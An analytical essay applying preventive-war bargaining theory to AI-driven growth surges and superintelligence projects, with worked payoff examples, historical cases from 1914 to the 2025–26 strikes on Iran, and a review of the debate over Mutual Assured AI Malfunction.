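If d is 0.9, the whole stream of benefits is worth 10. Let p be 0.6 and c be 2, so that by fighting the declining state loses the equivalent of a fifth of everything in dispute. If its chance of winning will fall to 0.2, the left side is 0.36 and the right side is 0.06, so it attacks. Fighting is worth 4 to it, while the best peace is worth 1. If its chance will fall by 0.02, to 0.58, the left side is 0.018, which is less than 0.06, so it keeps the peace. It attacks if the fall will be more than about 0.07.

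Both states would do better by splitting the benefits evenly forever than by fighting this war. Each would get 5 from the split, while the declining state would get 4 from fighting and the rising state less than 4 after subtracting its own costs. But once the declining state's chance of winning has dropped to 0.2, the rising state can take everything without provoking a war, and both states know this in advance.

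If war is costly enough, the declining state keeps the peace even when the shift is large. In this example the formula holds only up to a cost of 2, because at that cost the rising state can already take everything later and has nothing more to demand. Above that, the declining state compares 6 − c with 1, so it keeps the peace once the cost passes 5. At a cost of 50, five times the value of everything in dispute, an attack would make no sense.

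### How sensitive the condition is

The threshold depends heavily on how patient the states are and who makes the offers. If d were 0.99, a fall of less than half a percentage point would be enough for war, because a one-time cost is tiny beside benefits that go on almost undiminished. Powell objects to this feature in a related model of Fearon's and assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fraction f of the benefits. Powell also lets the declining state make the offers, so that it keeps whatever the two save by not fighting. For very patient states, war then follows if:

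s × (1 − f) > f

Here s is the rise in the other side's chance of winning from one period to the next. If war destroyed a fifth of the benefits, s would have to exceed 0.25, a much larger shift than in the earlier example. In both versions a large and rapid shift is dangerous, but we can't tell from either how large a shift any real government would tolerate.

Powell derives both from a single rule: bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides could save by avoiding war. The same rule covers concessions that themselves change the balance of power, such as a mountain pass or, today, a supply of advanced chips. A state can safely concede such things in steps if each one shifts the balance only slightly. A single large shift is dangerous because the recipient can then use its new strength to demand more.

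Powell describes two other reasons for war. The first is that deterring an attack costs money every year, so a state may prefer one expensive war to paying for deterrence indefinitely. A country whose rival's economy doubled every year might have to keep enlarging its armed forces to deter an attack. The second doesn't assume that a state acts as one person. Leaders might fight because a victory would help them stay in power, even if the country would be better off with a deal.

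### From doubling times to the risk of war

Applying the condition to economic growth requires an assumption about how output affects the chance of winning. In a simple example, two economies start out equal, only one of them grows, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined output. If a period lasts one year, d is 0.9 and c is 2, the right side of the condition is 0.07 in the first year.

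| Leader's doubling time | Rival's chance of winning after one year | Left side of the condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.49 | 0.005 | Peace |
| 4 years | 0.46 | 0.04 | Peace |
| 2 years | 0.41 | 0.077 | War |
| 1 year | 0.33 | 0.15 | War |

The rival would go to war if the leader doubled in size faster than about once every 2.2 years. Different assumptions would move this threshold, but the speed of growth matters more than the total amount. A leader that doubled every year would provoke an attack at the outset. A leader that doubled every four years would be eight times as large as its rival after twelve years, and the rival's chance of winning would have fallen from a half to a ninth. But the rival would not lose enough in any single year to make war worthwhile, so it would give up a little more each year.

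The motive for preventive war depends on the difference in growth between the leader and its rival. If the rival grew just as fast, its chance of winning would not change and it would have no such motive. The leader's consumption also matters because it slows growth. In Binder's estimates, consumption at today's typical rate lengthens the doubling time from about a year and a half to three years. In this illustration, the rival would go to war at the faster growth rate but not at the slower one.

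Nuclear weapons change the calculation more than any plausible difference in growth. Two equal states would each expect 5 − c from a war, while even the worst peace would give the declining state 1 in the current year. If c were 4 or more, starting a war would never be worthwhile for the declining state, however fast the leader grew, and c would be far higher in a nuclear war. This result assumes that a future peace can't be worth less than zero to a state. A government that expected to be occupied or destroyed might value its future below zero and accept greater losses in a war to avoid that outcome.

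AI could produce that fear if it threatened to neutralize a country's nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligent attacker, though a government might act on the fear anyway. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and argues that the risk of war is significant, mainly because of commitment problems. Burdette and Demelash, however, judge the probability low in absolute terms.

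### When arming is a choice

Everything so far rests on the assumption that neither state can stop the shift in power. In that case visibility is dangerous. The declining state attacks because it sees its odds worsening. If it had not noticed the shift, it would have kept the peace until it was too late to fight.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investments, and that visibility can then prevent war. If a rival can see an arms program clearly, it can threaten to attack as soon as the program begins. The state considering the program expects this and does not start, so neither the shift nor the war takes place. If a state can arm in secret, it may hope to finish the weapons before its rival can respond. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a program exists.

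A small invented game shows how mistaken wars arise. A state gives up 2 points to build a secret program and gains 10 if it completes it, in which case its rival loses 20. An attack by the rival always stops the program, but the state attacked loses 10 points and the rival loses 8. The rival always attacks a program it detects, and must decide whether to attack when it detects nothing.

Building is worthwhile only if the chance of detection, s, is low enough. If the rival never attacked without evidence, building would be worth 10 − 20s − 2, which is positive only when s is below 0.4. Below that level the state sometimes builds, so the rival cannot treat a lack of evidence as proof of innocence. The rival attacks on suspicion just often enough to leave the state indifferent between building and not building. The state builds just often enough that a rival who has seen no evidence puts the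 chance of a program at 40 percent, the point at which an attack is barely worthwhile.

| Chance of detecting a program | Chance that the state builds one | Chance of attack when the rival sees nothing | Overall chance of attacking an innocent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 80% | 48% |
| 20% | 45% | 67% | 36% |
| 30% | 49% | 50% | 26% |
| Above 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mistaken wars become less common as detection improves, and above 40 percent the threat alone keeps the peace. These percentages depend on invented payoffs, but Jelnov, Tauman, and Zeckhauser, in *Attacking the Unknown Weapons of a Potential Bomb Builder*, find a similar pattern in a richer game, where less accurate intelligence makes the observer more aggressive. They also find that the observer can attack a state even when intelligence correctly shows that it has no weapons program, because the state refuses a full inspection,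 which may harm it in ways unrelated to weapons.

### Estimates of a rival's progress

Governments often know that a rival has a program but not how far it has progressed. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models a new technology that reaches each state at an uncertain time, so a state decides whether to attack based on the shift it expects rather than the one that later happens. War becomes more likely when the expected shift is large, probable and lasting. A state may attack to prevent a shift that would never have come, or ignore one that does come. Bas and Coe think the United States held back from attacking the Soviet Union in the late 1940s partly because it expected the Soviet bomb to take much longer than it did.

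The earlier condition can include this uncertainty. If m is the chance that power will shift in the next period, the left side becomes d × m × (p − q). In the example with a large shift, this is 0.36 × m, so a one-in-six chance is enough to make the declining state attack. If an intelligence service's alarms are genuine about a third of the time, as in the earlier example, an alarm could therefore lead the state to attack even though it is probably false.

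Bas and Coe find that states may have reason to fear later wars as well as a worse peace. Fearon assumes that power shifts in one direction, so the declining state can keep making concessions. But if either side might acquire the technology next, each may expect a war once one of them has it, which makes fighting now more attractive. Two countries that both hoped to begin an AI growth surge would be in this position.

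*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that can see only part of a rival's nuclear program. If the two have no deal, the observer attacks only when the rival's success seems imminent. The observer may learn of progress late or overestimate it, so the model produces surprise acquisitions of the bomb as well as crises and wars based on mistakes. Bas and Coe report that intelligence estimates of a program's progress explain how most real confrontations of this kind turned out. They also warn that better monitoring can encourage a state to seek the bomb. Better monitoring has the same side effect in the invented game at low levels of detection, because a state that trusts its monitoring is less likely to attack when it sees nothing.

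### Why growth is harder to deter

The peaceful outcome in Debs and Monteiro's argument depends on a threat to attack if the other side arms. Such a threat is much harder to apply to economic growth, which has no single starting point because thousands of firms decide separately to buy robots, build workshops and expand power plants. A rival could announce that it would attack if the leader's output passed some level, but the leader could stop just short of that level, exceed it slightly or dispute the figures. In the slow case in the table, no single year's growth would justify a war, so the leader would have little reason to believe the threat.

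The leader would also lose far more by stopping a surge than by giving up a weapon. In the invented game, a country abandons a program worth a net 8 to avoid losing 10 in an attack. Suppose instead that a surge is worth 100 and that an attack would reduce this by 30 by destroying some plants and delaying the rest. The country would keep growing even if an attack were certain, because it would still gain 70. Threats work better if an attack can end the surge permanently, which would be hard when the growth is spread across a whole economy.

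This weakness also affects the basic theory. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. Fearon's model assumes that war settles everything, so a declining state that wins need not worry about the future again. But a state can rebuild its bombed economy, and its promises will be no more credible than before. Bas and Coe acknowledge that a limited attack might have to be repeated, and that whether a state prefers one to a decisive war depends on how much the attack achieves for its cost. An attack that delayed a surge by a year would be worth less to a rival than the condition implies, unless the rival could use that year to catch up.

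Another, more hopeful difference between growth and weapons is that growth can make other countries richer, whereas the condition assumes a fixed amount to divide. Suppose that in the first example the rising state's growth permanently multiplies the benefits from the second period onward, while an early war would end the growth and leave the winner with today's amount. The declining state then prefers peace once benefits grow about 2.7-fold, even though its chance of winning falls to 0.2, because a smaller share of the much larger economy is worth more to it than a good chance of winning the old one.

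That calculation works only if the two states are competing for goods. Cheap imports and medicines would not compensate a government for losing control of disputed territory or its ability to defend itself. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* similarly argues that many people and institutions value power for its own sake, and that a promise to share only the benefits might not satisfy them. Rivals would therefore have more to gain from peace during a surge, but they would still have their main reason to fear the surge.

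Threats would be more useful against particular choices within a surge, such as a government's decision to hold down consumption so that factories multiply faster, or to switch its robots to arms production. Rivals could try to deter these without demanding an end to growth. They might see a sharp rise in the share of output going into machinery, but they would be much less likely to notice robots switching to arms production.

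A rival would also have less time to deter a surge than a bomb program. David Lake, replying to Debs and Monteiro on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, notes that in their model an investment strengthens a state only after a lag, which gives its rival an opportunity to attack. A surge has almost no lag, unlike a bomb program, which has a long one, so a rival that waits for more certainty faces a stronger opponent every month.

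### Whether partial visibility is the worst case

A rival might seem most dangerous when it can see only part of a surge, because a rival that sees nothing has no reason to attack, and one that sees everything can make precise threats and check compliance with a deal.

The invented game supports only part of this. It was most dangerous when the rival saw nothing, because the rival knew that a secret program was possible. Hiding a program preserves peace only if the other government suspects nothing, as wartime Germany suspected nothing about the Manhattan Project. Any major power today is unlikely to be that unsuspecting about AI, so making an AI buildout harder to see would probably make rivals more suspicious without making them safe to ignore.

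Uncertainty can also make a rival less likely to go to war. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that must estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and finds that standard theories predict too many wars because they assume states know how power will shift. A sudden advantage threatens peace less than those theories suggest, and the study finds support for this in data on power shifts and wars between states. A government that sees one year of rapid growth may reasonably doubt that it will continue. But it would have less reason for doubt after a second and third year, so uncertainty would do less to prevent war as a real surge went on.

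The two findings concern different kinds of uncertainty. Doubt about how large a shift will be lowers the loss a rival expects and gives it a reason to wait. Doubt about whether the other side is secretly breaking its word makes threats and agreements less useful. An AI growth surge might reduce the first kind but not the second. Rivals could see factories and power plants multiplying, which would make the shift hard to deny, but they could not see how capable the leader's AI was or verify a promise to keep the robots out of arms plants. That could be more dangerous for a rival than either a fully visible surge whose limits it could check or an ambiguous one that might be an ordinary boom.

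The timing of an attack would also be harder to predict than in a nuclear standoff. A government watching a rival's bomb program can wait until the bomb seems nearly finished before attacking. Bas and Coe, in their work on nonproliferation deals, find that a deal also becomes more likely as that moment approaches. A surging economy has no such point, so the rival would have to decide for itself how much growth was too much, and the leader might not know where that limit was until after crossing it.

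## How states have reacted to a rival's visible growth

Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 each went to war while watching a rival's military buildup, which they expected to overwhelm them within about three years. The United States watched the Soviet Union and then China develop nuclear weapons and considered attacking each, but did not. All four buildups were at least partly visible, so visibility alone can't explain why two led to war.

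### Germany and Russia's plans for 1917

Germany's war plan relied on Russia mobilizing slowly. Most of the German army would attack France first, and it had about six weeks to win before Russia could deploy its full strength in the east. Russia was shortening that interval by building railways with French loans. According to the historian Norman Stone, it could send 250 trains a day toward its western border in 1910 and 360 in 1914, and it planned for 560 in 1917. In the summer of 1914 it also adopted the Great Program, which would add about 470,000 men, or roughly 40 percent, to the peacetime army by 1917.

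German leaders could learn from the press when Russia was expected to be ready for war. In March 1914 the Kölnische Zeitung, a leading German newspaper, warned that Russia would be ready in three years. That spring Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, urged the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, to bring about a preventive war while Germany could still win. Jagow recalled after the war that he had refused, partly because Germany's economic position was improving. In July, after the assassination of the Austrian heir at Sarajevo, Germany backed Austria against Serbia, knowing that Russia might intervene. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg admitted privately in 1918 that the war had been, in a sense, preventive.

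Historians disagree about how much this fear mattered. In The Origins of Major War (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that German leaders wanted war because of Russia's growth and maneuvered Russia into mobilizing first. Fritz Fischer, whose work reopened the debate in the 1960s, also blamed Germany but emphasized its ambition more. Christopher Clark's The Sleepwalkers (2012) divides responsibility among several governments. The evidence about Bethmann is also weak. His aide Kurt Riezler's diary describes him worrying about Russia's growth in July 1914, but some historians doubt that the surviving entries are the originals.

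Germany could also have responded by arming faster. Niall Ferguson calculates that it spent a smaller share of its income on defense than France or Russia did, so it could have spent more if its politicians had agreed on who would pay. Jack Snyder writes that all the continental powers, including Russia, thought 1914 a better time to fight than later, although they could not all have been declining relative to one another. A rising state should try to buy time, yet Russia stood by Serbia three years before its own program was due to finish. The closing window explains why Moltke wanted a war much better than it explains why war broke out in Europe that summer.

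### Japan and the American fleet

Japan faced a larger and better documented shift. On July 19, 1940, President Roosevelt signed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which authorized 1,325,000 tons of new warships, including 18 aircraft carriers, and enlarged the planned American fleet by about 70 percent. Japan had already left the Washington Naval Treaty, which had limited both navies, but it could not build nearly as fast. Its planners calculated that their fleet would fall from about 70 percent of American strength in late 1941 to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. By that projection, the American fleet would double relative to Japan's in about two and a half years.

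Japan's dependence on imported oil gave it a much shorter deadline. The United States supplied about 80 percent of Japan's oil and cut it off in the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that the reserves would last two years, or a year and a half in wartime. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, about four months after the embargo began and nearly seventeen months after the navy act.

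The order of events suggests that the embargo mattered more to the decision than the shipbuilding program. Copeland's Economic Interdependence and War (2015) takes this view, arguing that states fight when they expect to lose the trade they depend on. Naval historians reply that the shipbuilding program explains why Japan's admirals, many of whom doubted they could win a long war, thought waiting would be worse. Eri Hotta's Japan 1941 (2013) puts more weight on the leaders, who had private doubts but would not take responsibility for backing down. Japan could have had peace by withdrawing from China, where it had been fighting since 1937.

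Japan's choice also shows that a much weaker state may attack. By a common estimate, Japan had 3.5 percent of the world's war-making capacity in 1937, while the United States had nearly 42 percent. Japan's leaders hoped that early victories would persuade the Americans to settle. A country that denied its rival advanced chips during an AI growth surge would put that rival under the same two pressures, a widening gap and a shortage that got worse each month.

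### American talk of attacking the Soviet Union

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders knew this would not last. According to the military historian Gentile, the idea of striking first became widespread among American planners, though leaders were often cryptic about it because it went against the American ideal of never throwing the first blow. In A "Wasting Asset" (1988), Marc Trachtenberg finds such thinking throughout the years from 1945 to 1954, and in more respectable circles than historians had supposed.

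Some American officials spoke openly about starting a war. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the United States should be willing to start one "to compel cooperation for peace", and the State Department disowned the speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended Orvil Anderson, the general who ran its Air War College, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

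NSC-68, the policy review of April 1950, estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough for a devastating surprise attack. It still rejected preventive war, on moral grounds and because a first strike probably would not force a surrender. In June 1950 the United States was far ahead, with nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them to Soviet targets, but it doubted that it could win quickly. A military committee had concluded in 1949 that even an atomic attack on seventy cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, and the Soviet army might have responded by overrunning Western Europe.

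The question of preventive war came up again after the Soviets tested a thermonuclear device. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a memo to his secretary of state whether an endless arms race might oblige the United States to start a war at a time of its choosing. By the end of 1954 his administration had formally ruled out preventive war.

Trachtenberg argues that the shifting balance influenced American policy anyway. Washington was cautious about widening the Korean War in 1950 and 1951, when it felt weak, and became more willing to take risks after building up its forces. It could build them up because the American economy was about three times the size of the Soviet one. The United States was losing its monopoly on one weapon, whereas Germany in 1914 expected Russia to surpass it in overall strength.

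### Planning against China's bomb

President Kennedy came closer to attacking China than Eisenhower had come to attacking the Soviet Union. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstruct the planning from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. Another remembered him musing about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's few nuclear plants. From June 1961, Kennedy tried unsuccessfully to interest the Soviet Union in joint pressure on China.

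By December 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had a plan for conventional air raids, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well. Other officials considered dropping in sabotage teams from Taiwan. No civilian official had yet worked out in detail whether an attack was worth it.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, assessed China's nuclear program in two studies. In the first, from 1963, he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power, because American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach America. He expected China's leaders to remain cautious and to want the bomb mainly as a deterrent. In the second, from April 1964, he found that an attack would delay the program by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground with better air defenses. The United States might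 also miss some of the targets, and China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

Johnson was right to worry about targets. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they were watching a suspected reactor at Baotou. The bomb used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, a plant they had photographed as early as 1959 and believed was behind schedule. The plant had produced its first satisfactory material in January 1964. On August 26, American intelligence still estimated that the first test would come after the end of 1964, even though satellite images showed a test tower going up.

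On September 15, Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers recommended letting China's nuclear test happen rather than launching an unprovoked attack alone, and Johnson agreed. He was running for reelection as the peace candidate and was anxious to avoid a war with China over Vietnam. Ten days later, the Soviet ambassador showed no interest in joint action. China tested its bomb on October 16, and the aggression Kennedy had feared did not follow. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would almost certainly have done more harm than good. But by their account, an attack came closer to happening than the outcome implies, since Kennedy died before either study could have changed his mind.

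### Two slow economic rises

A rival's economic growth has provoked less talk of war than its weapons have. Between 1880 and 1913, the American share of world manufacturing rose from about 15 percent to 32 percent, while Britain's fell from 23 percent to 14 percent. Britain responded by making concessions to the United States. It accepted arbitration of a Venezuelan border dispute after American threats in 1895, let the United States build and fortify a Central American canal alone, and reduced its own naval forces in the Caribbean.

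Lord Salisbury, who was prime minister for most of those years, regretted in 1902 that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War to keep the United States at a manageable size. "Two such chances are not given to a nation", he wrote. By then Canada was hard to defend, Germany was building a fleet much closer to home, and Britain bought much of its food from America. Kori Schake's Safe Passage (2017) attributes the peaceful outcome largely to the two countries' sense that they were alike. The political scientist Christopher Layne thinks Britain was too stretched to take on another enemy. Both explanations fit the British concessions, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

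China's growth is the closest precedent for a visible economic surge. Its economy grew about 10 percent a year from 1990 to 2010, doubling roughly every seven years. At market exchange rates, it grew from 6 percent of the size of the American economy in 1990 to about three-quarters in 2021, and has slipped back since. The United States could see this growth in trade statistics and in the Chinese goods in its stores. For two decades it responded mainly by trading more with China, and it supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. It did not impose broad tariffs until 2018 or sweeping controls on advanced chips until 2022.

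American companies were making money in China, and many officials expected trade to make its government more liberal. Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who both worked on China policy under President Obama, admitted in 2018 that Washington had put too much faith in its power to shape the country. Both states also had nuclear weapons, so by the time American leaders agreed that China was a rival, an attack would have been extremely dangerous, and restricting technology was the strongest measure they were willing to take. An observer during an AI surge could misjudge a rival in the same way, but in far less time.

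### Strikes on Iraq and Iran

States have sometimes tried to stop a feared shift in power by destroying a few buildings. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann surveys cases in which governments bombed nuclear sites or considered it, and finds that such attacks are relatively rare.

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which Iraq had bought from France in 1976. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Israel argued that it had to strike before the reactor began operating, because an attack after that could cause a meltdown.

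The raid succeeded militarily, but its effect on Iraq's nuclear ambitions is much less clear. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that it substantially delayed an Iraqi bomb, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, finds from new Iraqi sources that the attack set off a new covert weapons program. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower, harder technical route. Even so, ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and it had moved the work from a reactor that foreigners could watch to places they mostly did not know about.

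Israel began striking Iran on June 13, 2025, attacking several nuclear sites, and the United States bombed three of them on June 22. Iran had by then accumulated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear inspectors. That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. According to Just Security's *Why War?*, American intelligence agencies believed that Iran's supreme leader had not ordered a bomb, but Israel had concluded that Iran was about to rush for one. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, told senators that the absence of an order meant little when Iran had enriched so much uranium so quickly.

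President Trump declared Iran's enrichment plants "obliterated", but NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) reported that the first American intelligence assessment found a delay of only a few months. Later estimates implied a somewhat longer delay of about six months. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026) reported that analysts thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months before the strikes and would need nine to twelve months afterward.

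The bombing of Iran that began on June 13, 2025 also kept inspectors from seeing parts of its nuclear program. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before, and the IAEA had planned to visit on the 13th. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Early in 2026, commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

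On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and this time a regional war followed. Iran struck American allies and blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz. The Pentagon put the war's cost to the United States at $48.3 billion as of November. Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters reported in May that American estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed since the previous summer, though most of the new attacks had hit conventional military targets. In July, American analysts judged that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

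By late November 2026, Iran's three enrichment plants known to have been operating before the strikes had been destroyed or badly damaged, but its highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. Inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran argues that the attacks made inspections impossible (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The US and Iran were negotiating quietly in November (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*).

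The destruction of the plants set Iran back, and nobody outside the country can yet say whether it has begun a covert program as Iraq did. But the attackers gave up much of their view of the program for a delay that their own analysts estimated in months. A rival that bombed data centers or robot factories could face the same tradeoff, because the owner would have a strong reason to rebuild them where satellites couldn't identify them.

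### Decline and war in general

Copeland concludes from cases like these that major wars usually begin when a militarily dominant state expects a deep and unavoidable decline. In his account, the state most likely to attack is strong in arms but weaker in the economy, population and resources that will support future arms, because it can win now but could not catch up later. Germany in 1914 fits this description fairly well if Copeland is right about what its leaders wanted, but Japan does not, because it was never the stronger power.

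Levy is more cautious, arguing that the preventive motive is neither necessary nor sufficient for war and that leaders can respond to decline by arming, finding allies or making concessions. The American cases support him, since the United States had the motive in both 1950 and 1963 and its leaders chose alternatives to preventive war both times.

The best-known statistic comes from Graham Allison's Destined for War (2017), which lists sixteen cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them ended in war. Even if these were a random sample, there are so few cases that the true rate of war could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 93 percent.

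Allison's cases are not a random sample, and critics have focused on how he chose them. Joseph Nye objects that it is unclear what counts as a case. The list omits the peaceful transition between Britain and Germany in 1871, when Britain, then the leading power, did not intervene as Prussia created a German empire. Adding eight overlooked peaceful cases would lower the share of wars from three-quarters to a half. Some of the wars also fit the theory badly. Allison counts Japan in 1941 as a rising power challenging the United States, but Japan attacked because it was about to fall behind. In 1914 Germany was at least as worried about Russia's rise as Britain was about Germany's. Both of Allison's cases since 1945 ended without a war between the powers, which suggests that nuclear weapons have made the older record a poor guide.

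### Speed, cost, alternatives and intent

The table compares what each worried state expected and what else it could have done.

| Worried state | Shift it saw | Time involved | Main alternative to attack | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Russian army growing about 40 percent, with faster railways | About 3 years | Higher arms spending | War |
| Japan, 1941 | Its fleet falling from 70 to 30 percent of America's | About 3 years | Withdrawal from China | War |
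| United States, 1949–54 | Soviet Union going from one test to 200 bombs | 5 years | Rearmament and alliances | Restraint |
| United States, 1961–64 | China approaching its first bomb | Several years | Deterrence and trade controls | Restraint |
| Britain, 1880–1913 | America's share of manufacturing doubling | 33 years | Concessions | Accommodation |
| United States since 1990 | China's economy growing from 6 to about 75 percent of America's | 31 years | Trade, later restrictions | Engagement, then rivalry |
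| Israel, 1981 | Iraqi reactor nearing operation | 5 years from purchase | Diplomacy | One air raid |
| Israel and United States, 2025 | Iran stockpiling uranium enriched to 60 percent | About 4 years | Negotiation | Strikes, later war |

The balance of power shifted faster before the two wars than during the slow economic rises, but it also shifted within a few years in the Soviet case. The expected damage from war better explains the restraint in the nuclear cases, though Germany and Japan both accepted enormous risks. The cases differ most clearly in the alternatives to war that leaders had. The United States could outbuild the Soviet Union and deter China, and Britain could accept losing influence in the Caribbean. Japan's leaders saw no acceptable alternative, while Germany's leaders had one but failed to use it.

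How dangerous leaders thought it was to wait depended on what they believed the rival intended. Moltke thought Russia would attack once it was ready, whereas Robert Johnson expected a nuclear China to stay cautious. Johnson turned out to be right, but nobody can check Moltke's forecast, because war began before Russia was ready. Leaders also describe a rival's intentions in ways that justify what they already want to do, so their statements are weaker evidence than the dates and tonnages.

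None of these states faced growth as fast as an industrial explosion could be. Japan expected the naval balance to worsen 2.3-fold in three years, but an economy that doubled every year would gain that much on a stagnant rival in about fifteen months. The American government took more than three years, from Kennedy's first approach to the Soviets until September 1964, to decide against attacking China's nuclear plants. An economy doubling every year would have grown more than ninefold in that time.

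## Sabotage and attack as responses to a rival's AI project

Some countries that feared an enemy's nuclear program bombed it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to treat a rival's bid for superintelligence in much the same way. They also think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace, because a state that expects its rivals to disable a project has less reason to start one. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one.

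MAIM is mainly about an intelligence explosion, not the growth of factories. The argument has four premises:

- Governments see the stakes. They understand that a rival with sole control of superintelligence could dominate them, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone.
- They can watch the rival's progress, largely by spying, and so know when to act.
- They can disable the project, because frontier AI depends on huge data centers and a fragile supply chain.
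- The rival fears a wider war, so it gives way and doesn't fight for its project.

If all four hold, no state makes a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues offer this partly as a forecast and partly as a policy. To make the standoff more stable, they propose that states spell out a ladder of escalation, from spying through covert sabotage to open attacks on data centers. They also propose that states put data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals verify what happens inside.

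### Whether a rival would see the stakes

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers whether China would sabotage an American project to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) if the United States were ahead. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if America alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. American laboratories probably can't keep Chinese spies out, and a takeoff lasting months or years would give Beijing time to notice. But influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Spies can also report what a laboratory has built much more easily than anyone can predict its effect on the balance of power.

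China might also understand the technology fully and still not expect to lose everything. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that it could steal the finished model to stay close behind. Its nuclear weapons would also protect it. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that no state could test an AI-planned strike on another's nuclear forces under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its command systems off outside networks. A government that accepted this reasoning would have much less reason to sabotage a rival's project.

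Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert as American ones. Their argument is convincing about preparation, but a state that prepares an attack may not order it. In the 1960s, the United States made plans to bomb China's nuclear plants but never carried them out. Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, for now, most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

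### Knowing when to act

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, published an early critique of MAIM in March 2025. As Mazarr restates it, AI development has no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Arnold's essay for AI Frontiers develops the point about intelligence. The leader might also reach superintelligence before anyone struck and then use it to block the attack, which gives the leader a reason to hurry and its rivals a reason to strike early. The RAND critics feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which two governments would watch each other almost to the point of paranoia.

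Wildeford and Delaney add that a leader could expand its computing power and training runs a little at a time, so that no single step would seem worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply by naming a threshold, the "intelligence recursion", at which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously rather than helping human researchers. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that a recursion could run its course in days or weeks. They answer that most projections allow months to years, and that with inspections in place, states could agree on earlier thresholds that leave more room for error. Even the quickest response estimated earlier took about two and a half months. Sabotage would therefore come far too late in Abecassis's scenario, and in the slower one it would arrive in time only if intelligence agencies and ministers acted with very little delay.

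The threshold is also hard to locate. METR estimates that AI already causes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, while people still direct the research. A company could go from there to full automation with no single day on which a foreign government could say it had crossed the threshold.

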